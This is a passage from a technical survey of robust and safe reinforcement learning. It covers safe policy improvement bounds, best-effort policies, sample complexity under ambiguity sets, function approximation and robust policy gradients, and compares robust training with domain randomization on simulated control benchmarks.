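and V_max is the largest absolute value that a policy can have. The guarantee is usually very weak. With 10 states, 4 actions, N = 1,000, γ = 0.9, 95% confidence and rewards between −1 and 1, V_max is 10 and the first term is 67.7. No two policies can differ by more than 20, so the bound says nothing. Bringing the first term down to 1 would take about 4.6 million samples per pair.

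In *More for Less*, Wienhöft, Suilen and colleagues (2023) found a tighter bound that replaces the exponential dependence on the number of states with a much milder one. It lowers the first term to about 52 in the same example, and with 100 states it lowers the term from 159 to about 64. Both figures are still far too large to be useful. According to *Data-Efficient Safe Policy Improvement Using Parametric Structure* (Engelen, Pérez and Suilen, 2025), users therefore often pick N by hand and compute the possible loss afterwards.

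SPIBB does much better in tests than its guarantee suggests. Laroche and colleagues generated 100,000 datasets for various problems, including a 5 × 5 grid where the only reward is for reaching the far corner. On the grid, the baseline scored 0.4 and the best possible score was 0.6. Planning in the nominal model improved on the baseline on average but sometimes produced disastrous policies, even with a lot of data. The baseline takes some actions so rarely that even a large dataset can contain only one or two samples of them, and a lucky sample makes a bad action look good. SPIBB scored at or above the baseline in nearly all settings, even when averaged over only the worst 1% of runs.

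On the same grid, policies from the ordinary robust MDP did worse on average than policies from the nominal model. The uncertainty set was large enough to be safe, but it made the robust policies useless in the real environment. They kept the agent near the centre, where the data were most plentiful and the estimated errors smallest, instead of guiding it to the goal. Everywhere else, the worst case was so bad that avoiding uncertainty was worth more than any reward the agent could reach.

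SPIBB's advantage depends on the baseline. On random problems with a poor baseline, planning in the nominal model did best, and SPIBB was too cautious when data were scarce. With a very good baseline, only the SPIBB methods were safe in the worst 1% of runs. Laroche and colleagues also tested a variant that may take poorly sampled actions less often than the baseline, but never more often. This variant has no safety guarantee, but it was usually safer and performed better than the original.

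Pooling observations is one way to get more out of the data. If a single slip probability affects many squares of an icy grid, for example, observations from all of them can count towards the same estimate. Engelen and colleagues combine pooling with a step that removes actions that cannot be optimal whatever the probabilities are. In some tests, these techniques needed a hundredth of the data or less. Pooling also makes a bad estimate more dangerous, because it affects many states at once, and the worst runs fell further below the baseline than with standard SPIBB. Engelen and colleagues point out that these losses stayed within the guarantee, but in their taxi problem the guarantee allowed a loss of about 2,895.

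A policy that performs well on average can still occasionally visit dangerous states. *Robust Probabilistic Shielding for Safe Offline Reinforcement Learning* (Galesloot, Rhemrev and Jansen, 2026) therefore adds a "shield", which restricts the policy to actions that the data and a list of unsafe states show to be safe. The shield improved both average and worst-case performance, particularly when data were scarce.

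All these methods work from a fixed dataset. In *Deep SPI*, Delgrange, Avalos and Röpke (2025) study an agent that learns a model of its environment while interacting with it. They prove that the policy improves monotonically when each update stays close enough to the current policy, and link this result to the accuracy of the learned model. On a standard set of Atari games, their algorithm did at least as well as strong existing methods.

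### Choosing among equally robust policies

A policy can sometimes do better in the real environment without lowering its worst-case value. Suppose the machine's owner can also buy a service contract. With the contract, a working machine earns 7 per step and fails with probability exactly 0.10. Careful running also earns 7, but its failure probability can be anything up to 0.10. Both have a worst-case value of 36.84, so they tie under the max–min rule. But careful running is at least as good in every model and better in almost all of them. In the nominal model, it is worth 48.28 and the contract 36.84.

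Robust policy iteration can still end with the contract if it starts there, because careful running gets the same score and the tie-breaking rule keeps the current action.

*Best-Effort Policies for Robust Markov Decision Processes* (Abate, Badings and colleagues, 2025) proposes a better way to break ties between policies that are optimal in the worst case. One policy strictly dominates another if it does at least as well in every model in the ambiguity set and better in at least one. A policy is "best-effort" if no other policy strictly dominates it. The paper proves that for s-rectangular sets there is always a policy that is both best-effort and optimal in the worst case.

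A best-effort policy is often easy to find. The algorithm first computes all policies with the highest worst-case value, then keeps those with the highest best-case value. If only one policy remains, it must be best-effort, because any policy that dominated it would do at least as well in both the worst and best cases and so would also remain. If several remain, the algorithm compares how quickly their values change as the model moves between the worst and best cases.

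Abate and colleagues tested this on a slippery grid, where each move came in two versions. One had a known slip probability, and the other had an uncertain slip probability that was never higher than the known one. PRISM, a widely used program for analysing MDPs, chose the better version in 21% to 90% of states, depending largely on which version appeared first in the input. Adding the best-case step raised this to 100%. The step roughly doubled the running time on small grids but added only about 11% on a grid with 10,000 states.

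Best-effort policies help only when worst-case values are exactly equal. If the contract reduced the failure probability to 0.0999, its worst-case value would be 36.86, and it would be the only robust choice. The owner would then gain 0.02 in the worst case and give up 11.42 in the nominal model. Abate and colleagues suggest considering policies that are close to optimal in the worst case, but leave this to future work.

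## Which guarantees survive sampling, function approximation and gradient training?

Robust policy iteration requires the nominal probabilities, a separate value for every state and exact worst-case evaluations. A reinforcement learning agent usually has to learn from sampled transitions instead, approximate values with a limited number of features or a neural network, and change its policy in small gradient steps. Sampling, approximation and gradient steps each weaken a different part of the theory.

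### Why one sample is too optimistic

In ordinary reinforcement learning, one observed next state X is enough for a useful update because its value V(X) equals the nominal expectation on average, so the noise cancels over many small updates. This relies on the expectation being linear in the probabilities, which a worst-case expectation is not.

In the earlier example, three next states are worth 10, 5 and 0 and have nominal probabilities 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2. The nominal expectation is 6.5, and the worst case over a relative-entropy (KL) ball of radius 0.084 is 4.86. An agent that has seen one next state estimates that this state has probability 1. A KL ball of any radius around that estimate contains only the estimate itself, because the divergence is infinite for any distribution that gives weight to a state the estimate rules out. The agent's "worst case" is therefore the value of the sampled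 state, V(X), which averages 6.5, the same as the nominal expectation, so the update is not robust at all. With two samples per update the average is 5.67, still above the correct 4.86.

Other ambiguity sets have the same problem to a lesser degree. For a total-variation ball of radius 0.2, which lets the adversary move 0.2 of the probability, the true worst case is 4.5 and the one-sample estimate averages 5.2. On average, the estimate is never too low for these sets, because the worst-case expectation is a convex function of the nominal distribution, and the average of a convex function is at least its value at the average distribution.

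One remedy is to draw more samples for every update. According to Wang and Zhang (2026), in *Central Limit Theorem for Two-Time-Scale Approximate Distributionally Robust RL*, existing methods typically need a number of samples per update that grows at least as fast as 1/ε for a target accuracy ε. Another scheme draws a random number of samples with a bounded average, but it usually needs more than one. Earlier methods that work from single samples either have no proven convergence rate or converge slowly.

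Wang and Zhang avoid the inner minimum altogether. For a small KL radius δ,

worst-case expectation ≈ mean − √(2δ × variance)

In the example, this gives 4.90 instead of 4.86. The variance is the mean of the squared values minus the square of their mean, and a single sample gives an unbiased estimate of each mean. The agent keeps running averages of both for every state and action. It updates these averages quickly and uses the result to update its values more slowly. After n rounds, the random error shrinks at a rate of 1/√n.

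The values converge to the solution of the approximate equation. This solution differs from the true one by at most γδ/(1 − γ) times the spread of the approximate values. The proof also needs γ(1 + √(2δ)) to be below 1, which requires δ < 0.0062 for γ = 0.9 and δ < 0.000051 for γ = 0.99. The second limit would let the adversary move a probability of 0.5 by only half a percentage point. Wang and Zhang expect the method to work at much larger δ in many problems, and their experiment supports this.

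### How much data robust learning needs

An agent can first estimate the whole nominal model and then solve the robust problem around that estimate, instead of updating from single samples. The sample complexity is the number of samples it needs to find, with high probability, a policy whose worst-case value is within ε of the best. The results below assume a simulator that returns a random next state for any state and action. The ambiguity set's radius is fixed, so more data locate its centre more accurately but don't shrink the set.

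For rewards between 0 and 1, ordinary learning needs about

1 / ((1 − γ)³ε²)

samples per state-action pair, leaving out constants and logarithmic factors. Chen and colleagues give the corresponding result for a total-variation set of radius σ:

1 / ((1 − γ)² · max(1 − γ, σ) · ε²)

No algorithm can do better than this in the worst case, except by such factors. A chi-squared set, which limits Σ(p − q)²/q to σ, multiplies the ordinary number of samples by at most 1 + max(√σ, σ)/(1 − γ), and by at least 1 + σ/(1 − γ) in the hardest problems.

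KL sets took longer to understand. Early bounds contained a factor of e^(1/(1−γ)), which is about 10⁴³ for γ = 0.99. Wang, Bastian and colleagues (2026), in *Improved Sample Complexity of Robust Reinforcement Learning with KL Uncertainty Sets*, prove that for radii δ below 1 the multiplier is at most

1 + min( e^(δ/p), √δ/p, 1/p ) + √δ/(1 − γ)

where p is the smallest positive transition probability in the nominal model. They also give lower bounds for every radius.

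With γ = 0.99, ε = 1 and p = 0.01, the formulas give:

| Ambiguity set | Radius | Samples per state-action pair |
|---|---|---|
| None (ordinary learning) | 0 | 1 million |
| Total variation | 0.01 | 1 million |
| Total variation | 0.2 | 50,000 |
| Chi-squared | 0.2 | 21–46 million |
| Chi-squared | 1 | 101 million |
| KL | 0.2 | 24–90 million |
| KL | 4.6 or more | 100 |

(These numbers are useful only for comparison, since the omitted constants can be large. Equal radii in different rows also don't stand for equal errors.)

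Robust learning with a total-variation set can need less data than ordinary learning because the adversary makes the values of different states more similar. At every step, it can send the process to the worst state with probability σ, which shortens the advantage of starting in a good state. For γ = 0.99 and σ = 0.2, the values of the best and worst states differ by at most 1/(1 − 0.99 × 0.8) ≈ 4.8, compared with up to 100 in the ordinary problem. Smaller differences between the values of possible next states mean less noise in each sample.

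Part of the saving comes from measuring error in absolute terms rather than relative to the spread. An error of 1 is 1% of a spread of 100 but 21% of a spread of 4.8. To reduce the error to 1% of the smaller spread, the robust learner would need about 22 million samples per state-action pair.

Chi-squared sets need more data because their shape depends on the estimate. Suppose a machine's failure probability is 0.01 and the agent estimates it at 0.02. With a total-variation radius of 0.2, the worst failure probability becomes 0.22 instead of 0.21, so the error stays at 0.01. With a chi-squared radius of 0.2, the worst failure probability is q + √(0.2 · q(1 − q)), which is 0.055 for the true q and 0.083 for the estimate, so the error nearly triples to 0.028.

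For KL sets, the bound is the same as for ordinary learning if δ is below both (1 − γ)² and p. Once δ reaches log(1/p), the adversary can put all the probability on the worst next state that the nominal model allows. The exact probabilities then no longer matter, so the agent only has to see every possible transition once, which takes about 1/p samples per pair. For values of δ in between, Wang and colleagues' upper and lower bounds do not match.

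For the average-reward criterion, Lu and colleagues prove that learning a near-optimal robust policy takes at most about (spread/(pε))² samples per state-action pair, where the spread measures how much the starting state affects long-run total reward. The bound covers both (s,a)- and s-rectangular sets.

Chen and colleagues point out that the total-variation and chi-squared guarantees hold for any method that solves the estimated problem accurately. The agent can therefore use robust policy iteration, but the improvement theorem now applies to the estimated ambiguity set. If the estimated worst-case value of every policy is within η of the true one, a round of policy iteration can lower the true worst-case value by at most 2η.

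### When features break the contraction

When there are too many states to list, a common approach is to describe each state by a few numbers, called features, and approximate its value as a weighted sum of them. To update the values, the agent first applies the robust operator T_π, which usually produces values that no choice of weights can match exactly. It then projects the result onto the closest values that some weights can match, where "closest" normally means the smallest squared error averaged over the states the agent visits.

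T_π shrinks the largest difference between two lists of values to at most γ times its previous size. The projection never increases the average squared difference, but it can increase the largest difference. Applying the two in turn may therefore make the differences keep growing, which neither would do alone.

In a two-state example, the estimated values are w for state 1 and 2w for state 2, so w is the only weight. All rewards are 0, so the correct value is 0 in every model. In the nominal model, both states lead to either state with probability 0.5, but the adversary can raise either probability to 0.8. With γ = 0.99 and a starting weight of w = −1, the estimated values are −1 and −2. The adversary favours state 2, so the update's target is 0.99 × (−1.8) = −1.782 in both states. The least-squares fit is w = −1.069, which gives state 2 a value of −2.138. T_π reduces the largest absolute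 value from 2 to 1.782, but the projection then increases it to 2.138. Each further round multiplies w by 1.069, so the estimates diverge to minus infinity. Without an adversary, each round would multiply w by 0.89 and the estimates would converge to 0.

Tamar, Xu and Mannor (2013), in *Scaling Up Robust MDPs by Reinforcement Learning*, published in its final form in 2014, give a condition that rules this out. Let P̂ be the model that generates the data. There must be some β below 1 such that

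γ · P(s′ | s, π(s)) ≤ β · P̂(s′ | s, π(s))

for every model P in the ambiguity set and every pair of states. The robust operator is then a β-contraction in the average squared difference weighted by how often the agent visits each state. Since the projection never increases that difference, the combined update converges to a single answer.

The condition leaves little room for an adversary when γ is close to 1. With γ = 0.99, no model may make a transition more than 1/0.99 ≈ 1.01 times as likely as it is in the data. A probability of 0.1 can rise only to about 0.101, and a transition that never occurs in the data must be impossible in every model. The adversary can therefore move at most about 0.01 of the probability. A total-variation ball must have an even smaller radius, because the adversary can put the whole shift on the rarest next state. If that state has probability 0.1, the radius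 must be below about 0.001.

The usable range is even narrower because the error bound grows like 1/(1 − β). Setting β = 0.995 halves the permitted increase to about 0.5%, and the bound still allows an error on the order of 200 times the smallest that the features could achieve.

The condition is sufficient but not necessary. In the two-state example, it allows the adversary to raise a probability from 0.5 to 0.505, but the values diverge only when that probability exceeds 0.684. Tamar and colleagues knew of no weaker condition that would work for general features. They also showed that the updates can diverge when the condition fails in a single state, even if that state has an exact value of its own.

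The condition does not apply to transitions into terminal states, which helps in optimal stopping problems such as the option pricing that Tamar and colleagues used as their test. In these problems, if the condition holds for data from a policy that never stops, it holds for every policy. The condition is also unnecessary for "averagers", approximations in which each state's value is a weighted average of values at certain reference points. Averaging cannot increase the largest difference between two value functions, so the combined update contracts by γ for any rectangular ambiguity set.

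Ordinary reinforcement learning has a similar difficulty when an agent evaluates one policy with data from another, because the data don't come from the process being evaluated. An adversary creates this mismatch even when the policies are the same. *Reinforcement Learning under Model Mismatch* (2017) notes that it is unclear which states to sample so that the projected robust operator contracts, and instead proves convergence under an assumption on the discount factor.

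These convergence results apply to evaluating one fixed policy. Switching to the greedy policy for the resulting values can still lower the worst-case value, by at most the earlier bound for inexact evaluation. That bound depends on the largest error in any state, while the projection controls only an average error, so the error may be large in states the agent rarely visits. None of these proofs covers neural networks, which are not linear in their weights.

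### Following the gradient of a worst case

Policy gradient methods repeatedly adjust the action probabilities, or the parameters that determine them, by a small step in the direction that raises the expected return fastest. With a single known model, the return is a smooth function of the action probabilities, but the worst-case return over many models has kinks.

In the earlier example with two models, action A gives a reward of 1 in one model and 0 in the other, and B does the reverse. If the agent takes A with probability d, its worst-case value is the smaller of d and 1 − d, which has a sharp peak at d = 0.5. The slope is 1 below the peak and −1 above it, so it doesn't shrink as d approaches 0.5. An agent that starts at 0.45 and follows the slope in steps of 0.1 alternates between 0.45 and 0.55 forever.

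The objective isn't concave either, because the probabilities of successive actions multiply. If a reward requires the right action in two successive states, taken with probabilities x and y, the return is proportional to xy. At x = y = 0 the slopes in x and y are both zero, so a gradient method would stop there, at the worst policy. Starting some training runs in the later state helps, because the slope in y is then positive whatever x is.

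With such starts, the return has a property called gradient dominance: the distance from the optimum is at most a constant times the size of the gradient. A point where the gradient vanishes must then be optimal, even though the function isn't concave. Wang, Ho and Petrik (2022), in *Policy Gradient in Robust MDPs with Global Convergence Guarantee*, extend this to the worst-case objective. Since that objective has no gradient at its kinks, they use a smoothed version, called the Moreau envelope, which scores each policy by the best trade-off between the value of a nearby policy and its distance. The constant is roughly

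D · √(SA) / (1 − γ)

for S states and A actions, where D measures how much more often a policy can visit a state than training starts there. With 10 states, 4 actions, γ = 0.99 and equally likely starting states, D can be as high as 10, and the constant is then about 6,300. To guarantee a loss of at most 1 out of a possible 100, the smoothed gradient would have to be below 0.00016.

Their algorithm, double-loop robust policy gradient, alternates between two steps:

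1. The inner loop looks for the worst model for the current policy and stops when it is within a tolerance ε_t of the worst case.
2. The outer loop holds that model fixed, takes one ordinary policy gradient step, and projects the result back onto valid action probabilities.

Each tolerance must be at most γ times the previous one. The early rounds therefore need little computation, and the inner errors shrink fast enough not to prevent convergence. Pollatschek and Avi-Itzhak's shortcut also holds the adversary's response fixed, but it then solves for the values as if that response would never change. By contrast, a short gradient step changes the policy so little that the old response is still nearly the worst.

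For s-rectangular sets, the best policy found by policy gradient approaches the global optimum, but slowly. *Policy Gradient for Rectangular Robust Markov Decision Processes* (Kumar, Derman and colleagues, 2023) gives a number of steps that grows like 1/ε⁴, where ε is the error, so halving the error can take 16 times as many steps. Exact robust policy iteration with a discount factor of γ = 0.9 needs at most seven more rounds to halve the error.

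Wang and colleagues also state that the method reaches the optimum for non-rectangular sets if the inner loop is accurate enough. That seems too strong. Suppose an agent has two attempts to open a door by pressing button A or B, and only one button works, the same one both times. Pressing each button once always opens the door, while choosing by coin flip both times opens it with probability 0.75 in either model. At the coin-flip policy, the gradient for one model points towards pressing A more often, and the gradient for the other points in exactly the opposite direction. No small change raises both returns to first order, so the smoothed gradient is zero at a policy that isn't optimal, and gradient dominance fails.

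In place of the projection, the most common form of *policy mirror descent* multiplies each action's probability by e^(step size × score) and rescales the results to sum to 1. *Policy Gradient for Robust Markov Decision Processes* (2024) develops a double-loop version, again with shrinking tolerances. It proves global convergence for softmax policies too, the form neural networks normally use to represent action probabilities.

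### Does every gradient step improve the policy?

Wang and colleagues write that their method "monotonically reduces approximation errors", but these errors are the tolerances of the inner loop. The policy's worst-case value may still fall, so the algorithm returns the best policy it has found rather than the last one. In the example with the peak, a step of 0.1 from the optimum lowers the worst-case value from 0.5 to 0.4, even if the inner loop is exact.

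With an (s,a)-rectangular set and exact worst-case scores, however, the earlier improvement proof covers gradient steps as well. The adversary replies to each action separately, so one step of a new policy π′ followed by the old policy π is worth

Σ_a π′(a | s) · (worst-case score of a in s)

A mirror step shifts probability towards actions with higher scores, so it cannot lower the policy's average score. Neither can a projected gradient step. Hence T_π′ V^π ≥ V^π in every state, and the rest of the proof holds unchanged for any step size. For projected gradients, the inner loop must find the worst-case model for every action, including those the policy never takes, because a model can be worst for the current policy and still give an unused action too high a score.

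In the machine example, an owner who runs the machine normally half the time and carefully the other half has a worst-case value of 30.36. The scores are 29.13 for normal and 31.59 for careful running. A mirror step of size 0.5 raises the probability of careful running to 0.77 and the worst-case value to 33.29. Robust policy iteration would have raised the value directly to 36.84.

The argument also needs separate action probabilities for each state. If a few parameters control many states, a change that helps in one state may hurt in another. *Policy Gradient Learning for Distributionally Robust Markov Decision Processes under Wasserstein Ambiguity* (Hafsi, Mekkaoui and colleagues, 2026) obtains monotone improvement for such policies in problems with finitely many states and actions and a fixed number of steps. Each Wasserstein set then has finitely many corners, so the worst-case return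 is the minimum of finitely many smooth functions, one for each way of choosing corners.

At each iteration, the method collects all the choices of corners that are nearly worst for the current policy. A linear program then finds the direction that maximizes the smallest gain across them. If that gain is big enough, the method takes a step short enough to guarantee an improvement. Otherwise, it narrows its definition of "nearly worst" and tries again. No step lowers the worst-case value, because the method accounts for every model that could become the worst one during the step.

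The method's limit points are guaranteed only to be policies from which no direction gives a first-order gain, and Hafsi and colleagues don't show that these are optimal. Because the number of combinations of corners can be enormous, their practical version uses approximate values and gradients and in effect assumes that the worst model is unique. This version has no convergence proof.

On small problems with exact calculations, the gradients still led to the right policies. In one test, the agent sees the number of heads in ten coin tosses and can bet on whether the next ten will give more or fewer. Without robustness, it bets at every count except five. At a Wasserstein radius of 0.5, it doesn't bet when it sees three to seven heads, and at a radius of 2 it never bets. These policies matched those from an earlier study.

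### When robustness is a regulariser

For norm-ball sets, the inner minimum is the nominal expectation minus a penalty, as in the earlier formula with κ. This penalty is called a regulariser in machine learning. *Twice Regularized MDPs and the Equivalence Between Robustness and Regularization* (Derman, Geist and Mannor, 2021) shows that planning in the nominal model with a suitable penalty is the same as planning against an adversary.

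The simplest case has uncertain rewards. Suppose the errors in the rewards of a state's actions can form any list whose squares sum to at most α². The worst errors are proportional to the action probabilities, and they lower the expected reward by

α · √( Σ_a π(a | s)² )

With two actions, the penalty is α for a policy that always takes the same action and 0.71α for one that picks each with equal probability. The adversary thus gives the agent a reason to randomize, as do the entropy bonuses that many reinforcement learning algorithms add for other reasons.

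Errors in the transition probabilities add another penalty, which also depends on the values. For s-rectangular norm balls, Kumar and colleagues give the worst-case score of a policy as

nominal score − (α + γβκ(V)) · ‖π_s‖

where β is the radius for transitions, κ(V) is the same measure of variation as before, and ‖π_s‖ is a norm of the action probabilities. If the transition set limits an L1 distance, this norm is simply the largest action probability. In the earlier example of two actions with a shared radius of 0.4, κ was 5 and a coin flip had a nominal expectation of 6.25. The formula gives 6.25 − 0.4 × 5 × 0.5 = 5.25, as before.

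The formula mainly saves computing time. Kumar and colleagues calculate that, for an s-rectangular set, a gradient update takes about S²A operations with the formula and S⁴A³ with general convex optimization, up to logarithmic factors. With 100 states and 10 actions, the formula needs a million times fewer operations in theory. In their experiments, the method was about a hundred times faster than earlier robust gradient updates. The worst model is also simple, because the adversary shifts probability between next states in the same pattern everywhere and varies only the size of the shift.

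The formula also removes the sampling bias, because the penalty doesn't depend on the nominal probabilities. V(X) minus the penalty is therefore an unbiased estimate from a single sample.

In practice, Kumar and colleagues ignore the condition that no probability may become negative, and accept that the set may then include "absurd models" and lead to overly cautious policies. The improvement theorem can also fail, because every step of its proof needs the operator to be monotone, meaning that its output never falls when a value rises. In the earlier example with an L1 radius of 1.2, raising the best state's value from 10 to 11 lowers the formula's result from 0.5 to 0.4.

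With an R-contamination ambiguity set, the robust problem reduces to an ordinary MDP with discount factor γ(1 − R) if rewards don't depend on the next state, as Wang and colleagues show. In this set, the next state follows the nominal model with probability 1 − R, and an adversary chooses it otherwise. The adversary always chooses the state with the lowest value. This adds the same amount, γR times that lowest value, to the score of every state and action, so it doesn't affect which action is best. With γ = 0.9 and R = 0.1, the robust agent behaves exactly like an ordinary one with a discount factor of 0.81. It gives less weight to future rewards, but it doesn't treat the transitions that are hardest to estimate any differently from the others.

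### Ambiguity about the policy's own actions

*Distributionally Robust Reinforcement Learning* (Smirnova, Dohmatob and Mary, 2019) proposes a "distributionally robust policy iteration" to address a different risk, that an agent will rely on poor actions while it is still learning. The ambiguity set is a KL ball around the policy's action probabilities, and the environment stays fixed. The evaluation step uses the worst action probabilities in the ball, which give more weight to actions with low estimated values. As the ball shrinks over time, the method converges to the ordinary optimal policy.

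The resulting values are lower bounds on what the agent earns if its action probabilities stray within the ball. They don't cover errors in the transition probabilities. In the machine example, every policy earns at least 48.28 in the nominal model, so the lower bound cannot fall below that figure, however large the ball. But if the failure probabilities are really 0.3 and 0.10, an owner who flips a coin at each step earns only 30.36. If the policy always takes the same action in a given state, the KL ball contains only that policy, and the bound equals the policy's value in the nominal model.

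The guarantee covers an error in the environment only if the error has the same effect as a change of action, as when a robot's motor sometimes carries out the wrong command.

### Settings and guarantees

In this table, "monotone" means that no step lowers the true worst-case value over the environments in the ambiguity set.

| Setting | Monotone | Convergence |
|---|---|---|
| Known nominal model, rectangular set, exact robust policy iteration | yes | to the optimum |
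| Model estimated from samples, then solved exactly | only for the estimated set | with an error that shrinks as data accumulate |
| One-sample updates for a KL set, no correction | no | none to the robust values; the target is the ordinary values |
| Mean-and-variance updates for a small KL radius | no | with an error of order δ |
| Linear features, data condition met | no | evaluation converges, with error |
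| Averagers | no | evaluation converges, with error |
| Linear features, data condition not met | no | none in general |
| Gradient or mirror steps, (s,a)-rectangular set, exact scores for every action | yes | to the optimum, with suitable step sizes |
| Double-loop gradient, s-rectangular set | no | the best policy found approaches the optimum |
| Exact ascent over Wasserstein sets, fixed number of steps | yes | to a stationary point, which may not be optimal |
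| Robust actor–critic methods with neural networks | no | none proved |
| Ambiguity about action probabilities only | no | to the ordinary optimum, with no protection against a wrong model |

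## How robust are trained agents when their environment changes?

Agents that control simulated robots mostly use neural networks, and nobody has proved that a round of robust training improves their worst-case performance, so researchers test whether it helps by experiment. They usually train an agent in a simulator, freeze its policy, and then run it with a heavier body, a slipperier floor, delayed commands or noisy sensors. In these tests, robust training often works better than ordinary training, but it doesn't reliably beat the simpler method of training in many random versions of the simulator.

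### What the tests measure

A typical test varies a few physical parameters over a grid and reports the average return, the lowest return, or both. The lowest return differs from the worst-case value in the theory because a test tries only some of the models in an ambiguity set, which usually contains infinitely many. For example, testing normal running of the machine at failure probabilities of 0.05, 0.1 and 0.2 would give a lowest value of 35.71, but the worst-case value over the full set is 27.03.

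Noise in the measured returns has the opposite effect. Each return is an average over a few runs, and the lowest average tends to come from a setting where those runs were unlucky. If a policy's true return were 100 in each of 1,000 settings, and each measurement had a standard error of 5, the lowest measured return would be about 84.

The changed parameter, such as the mass of a robot's torso, also stays fixed during a run. A rectangular adversary could make the torso heavy at one step and light at the next. Zouitine, Bertoin and colleagues (2024) therefore describe the test sets in *RRLS*, their suite of six simulated control tasks, as non-rectangular.

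Random disturbances can do much less harm than deliberately chosen ones of the same size. In *Robust Gymnasium*, a benchmark with more than sixty tasks, Gu, Shi and colleagues (2025) had a language model choose the errors in a simulated four-legged robot's observations. These errors lowered the robot's return more than uniform noise from the same range did.

It also matters whether the agent encounters the disturbance during training. Gu and colleagues added random errors to the observations and actions of PPO, a standard deep learning algorithm, on a running task. Performance fell fastest when the errors appeared only during testing. But when they tested algorithms designed for robustness, they included the disturbances in training too, so those results show how well an agent learns in a disturbed environment and provide little evidence of how it copes with an unfamiliar one. Even so, one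 of the robust algorithms did much worse when gravity and wind kept changing than when they stayed constant.

### Three early methods and a simple rival

Pinto and co-authors introduced robust adversarial reinforcement learning (RARL) in 2017. It trains a second network to push the robot, up to a maximum force. The second network's reward is the negative of the agent's return, and the two networks train in alternation. *RobustRLlib* (Chen, Hu and colleagues, 2026), a library and benchmark of robust algorithms, allows forces of up to 5 newtons on the feet of a simulated walker.

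Mankowitz and co-authors (2020) instead added robustness to MPO, an existing algorithm for continuous control, by training against a small collection of simulator models.

Robust fitted Q-iteration (RFQI), by Panaganti and co-authors (2022), is the closest of the three to Iyengar's theory. It learns from a fixed dataset and replaces each ordinary update with a worst-case update over a total-variation ball. It is doubtful that such a ball describes physical changes well. In a deterministic simulator, the nominal model gives one next state probability 1. With the radius of 0.5 that Chen, Hu and colleagues use for a hopping robot, an exact adversary would move half of that probability to the worst state. This is the R-contamination adversary again, so with γ = 0.99 the agent would behave roughly like an ordinary one with a discount factor of 0.495 and look only about two steps ahead. RFQI only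 approximates the minimum, so the real effect is probably less extreme, but nothing in the ball corresponds to a heavier leg or a smoother floor.

Domain randomization has no adversary. It draws new simulator parameters ξ for each training run and, in the notation used so far, solves

max over policies π of ( average over ξ of V(π, P_ξ) )

*Sim-to-Real Powertrain Vibration Control via Model-Based Assisted Domain-Randomized Reinforcement Learning* (2026) notes that a wider range of ξ covers larger model errors but makes learning harder and can make the policy more cautious.

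Averaging and worst-case planning can lead to the same choice. Suppose each training run draws the machine's failure probability evenly from the full range, 0 to 0.3 for normal running and 0 to 0.10 for careful running. Normal running then earns 48.46 on average and careful running 49.92, so domain randomization also leads to careful running. If the upper limit for normal running were 0.2, the two methods would lead to different choices. Normal running would have the higher average, 57.20, but its worst case, 35.71, would still be below careful running's worst case, 36.84.

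### Worst-case training against randomization

RRLS allows a fairly direct comparison of training methods. Zouitine, Bertoin and colleagues trained agents on five tasks for five million steps, with ten random seeds per method, and tested them on a grid of masses and frictions. On the walking task, friction ranged from 0.1 to 4.0, with a nominal value of 0.7, and the masses of the torso and thigh also varied. All the methods build on TD3, a standard algorithm. M2TD3, the strongest robust method, trains a second network to find the physical parameters that most reduce the agent's estimated value. NR-MDP uses an adversary to disturb the agent's actions.

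The scores set TD3 to 0 and M2TD3 to 1 on every task. These are the averages over the five tasks:

| Method | Training | Lowest return on the grid | Average return on the grid |
|---|---|---|---|
| TD3 | nominal simulator | 0 | 0 |
| Domain randomization | random masses and frictions | 0.52 | 1.68 |
| M2TD3 | worst masses and frictions | 1 | 1 |
| RARL | worst pushes | 0.33 | −0.30 |
| NR-MDP | worst disturbances to actions | −0.58 | −0.58 |

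Each method does best on the quantity it optimizes, with M2TD3 scoring highest in the worst case and domain randomization scoring highest on average. But M2TD3's worst-case lead is uncertain, because the reported spreads, 1.01 for M2TD3 and 1.16 for domain randomization, are about twice the difference between the two scores. M2TD3 is clearly ahead on the four-legged robot, where it scores 1.0 and domain randomization scores 0.06. On the running task, domain randomization scores 1.07. Zouitine, Bertoin and colleagues suggest that the running robot is so stable that a cautious policy has little to protect it from.

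(The paper's text reverses the comparison of RARL with domain randomization. According to its own table, RARL has the better worst case on two tasks and domain randomization on three. On the hopping task, the nominal torso mass of 3.53 also lies outside the tested range of 0.1 to 3.0, which puts TD3 at an extra disadvantage.)

The much broader RobustRLlib benchmark compares 14 robust and six standard algorithms under 220 changes to walking, manipulation, navigation and driving tasks, with five seeds per method and 20 test runs per condition. Chen, Hu and colleagues sort the changes into four levels of severity. On the walking, running and hopping tasks, the mildest level changes gravity, body shape or motor strength by 10%, and the most severe changes them by 40%. For these three tasks, a score of 0 corresponds to a random policy and 100 to an expert one.

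The robust methods as a group scored 10.3 points higher than the standard ones at the mildest level and 5.1 points higher at the most severe. Part of this lead comes from the algorithms underneath. A robust method built on a good algorithm beats the average standard method even if its robust component does nothing, so it is fairer to compare each method with the algorithm it extends:

| Type of robust method | Lead over the average standard method | Gain over its own base algorithm (95% interval) |
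|---|---|---|
| Online, disturbed training environment | 9.6 | 6.6 (3.8 to 9.6) |
| Online, changed learning rule | 9.5 | 5.5 (2.8 to 8.3) |
| Offline, changed learning rule | 2.9 | 3.8 (0.8 to 6.4) |
| Offline, changed data | 7.6 | −0.1 (−2.7 to 2.1) |
| Offline, generated transitions | 9.8 | 2.5 (−0.3 to 4.9) |

(Online methods keep interacting with the simulator, while offline methods learn from a fixed dataset.)

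The last column is based on only one to three methods per row, and leaves out RFQI because it has no matching base algorithm. The gain of 5.5 also includes an effect of longer training. ATLA, which trains an adversary to falsify the agent's observations, ran for about five million steps, against two million for its base algorithm PPO. Chen, Hu and colleagues kept these budgets because the original ATLA paper used them, but the comparison doesn't separate the benefit of the adversary from that of the extra steps.

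In separate tests on the hopping robot, domain randomization combined with SAC (another standard algorithm) did best against changed dynamics and delayed commands. A version of ATLA did best against noisy observations and disturbed actions.

The choice of standard algorithm seems to matter less for randomization. Hamed, Naik and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking the Suitability of Reinforcement Learning Algorithms Under Practical Transfer Constraints*, trained three very different algorithms on 18 tasks with five widths of randomization. All three could benefit from randomization, and none had a consistent advantage. How much a given width helped depended on the task, the algorithm, and whether the test settings were close to the nominal ones or shifted away from them.

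### A newer adversarial method

The strongest recent result for worst-case training comes from Kim and Sreenath (2026), in *Robust Adversarial Policy Optimization Under Dynamics Uncertainty*. Their method, RAPO, has two adversaries. One works on a collection of simulators with different physical parameters and gives each a weight proportional to

(its original weight) · exp( −β × the policy's estimated value in that simulator )

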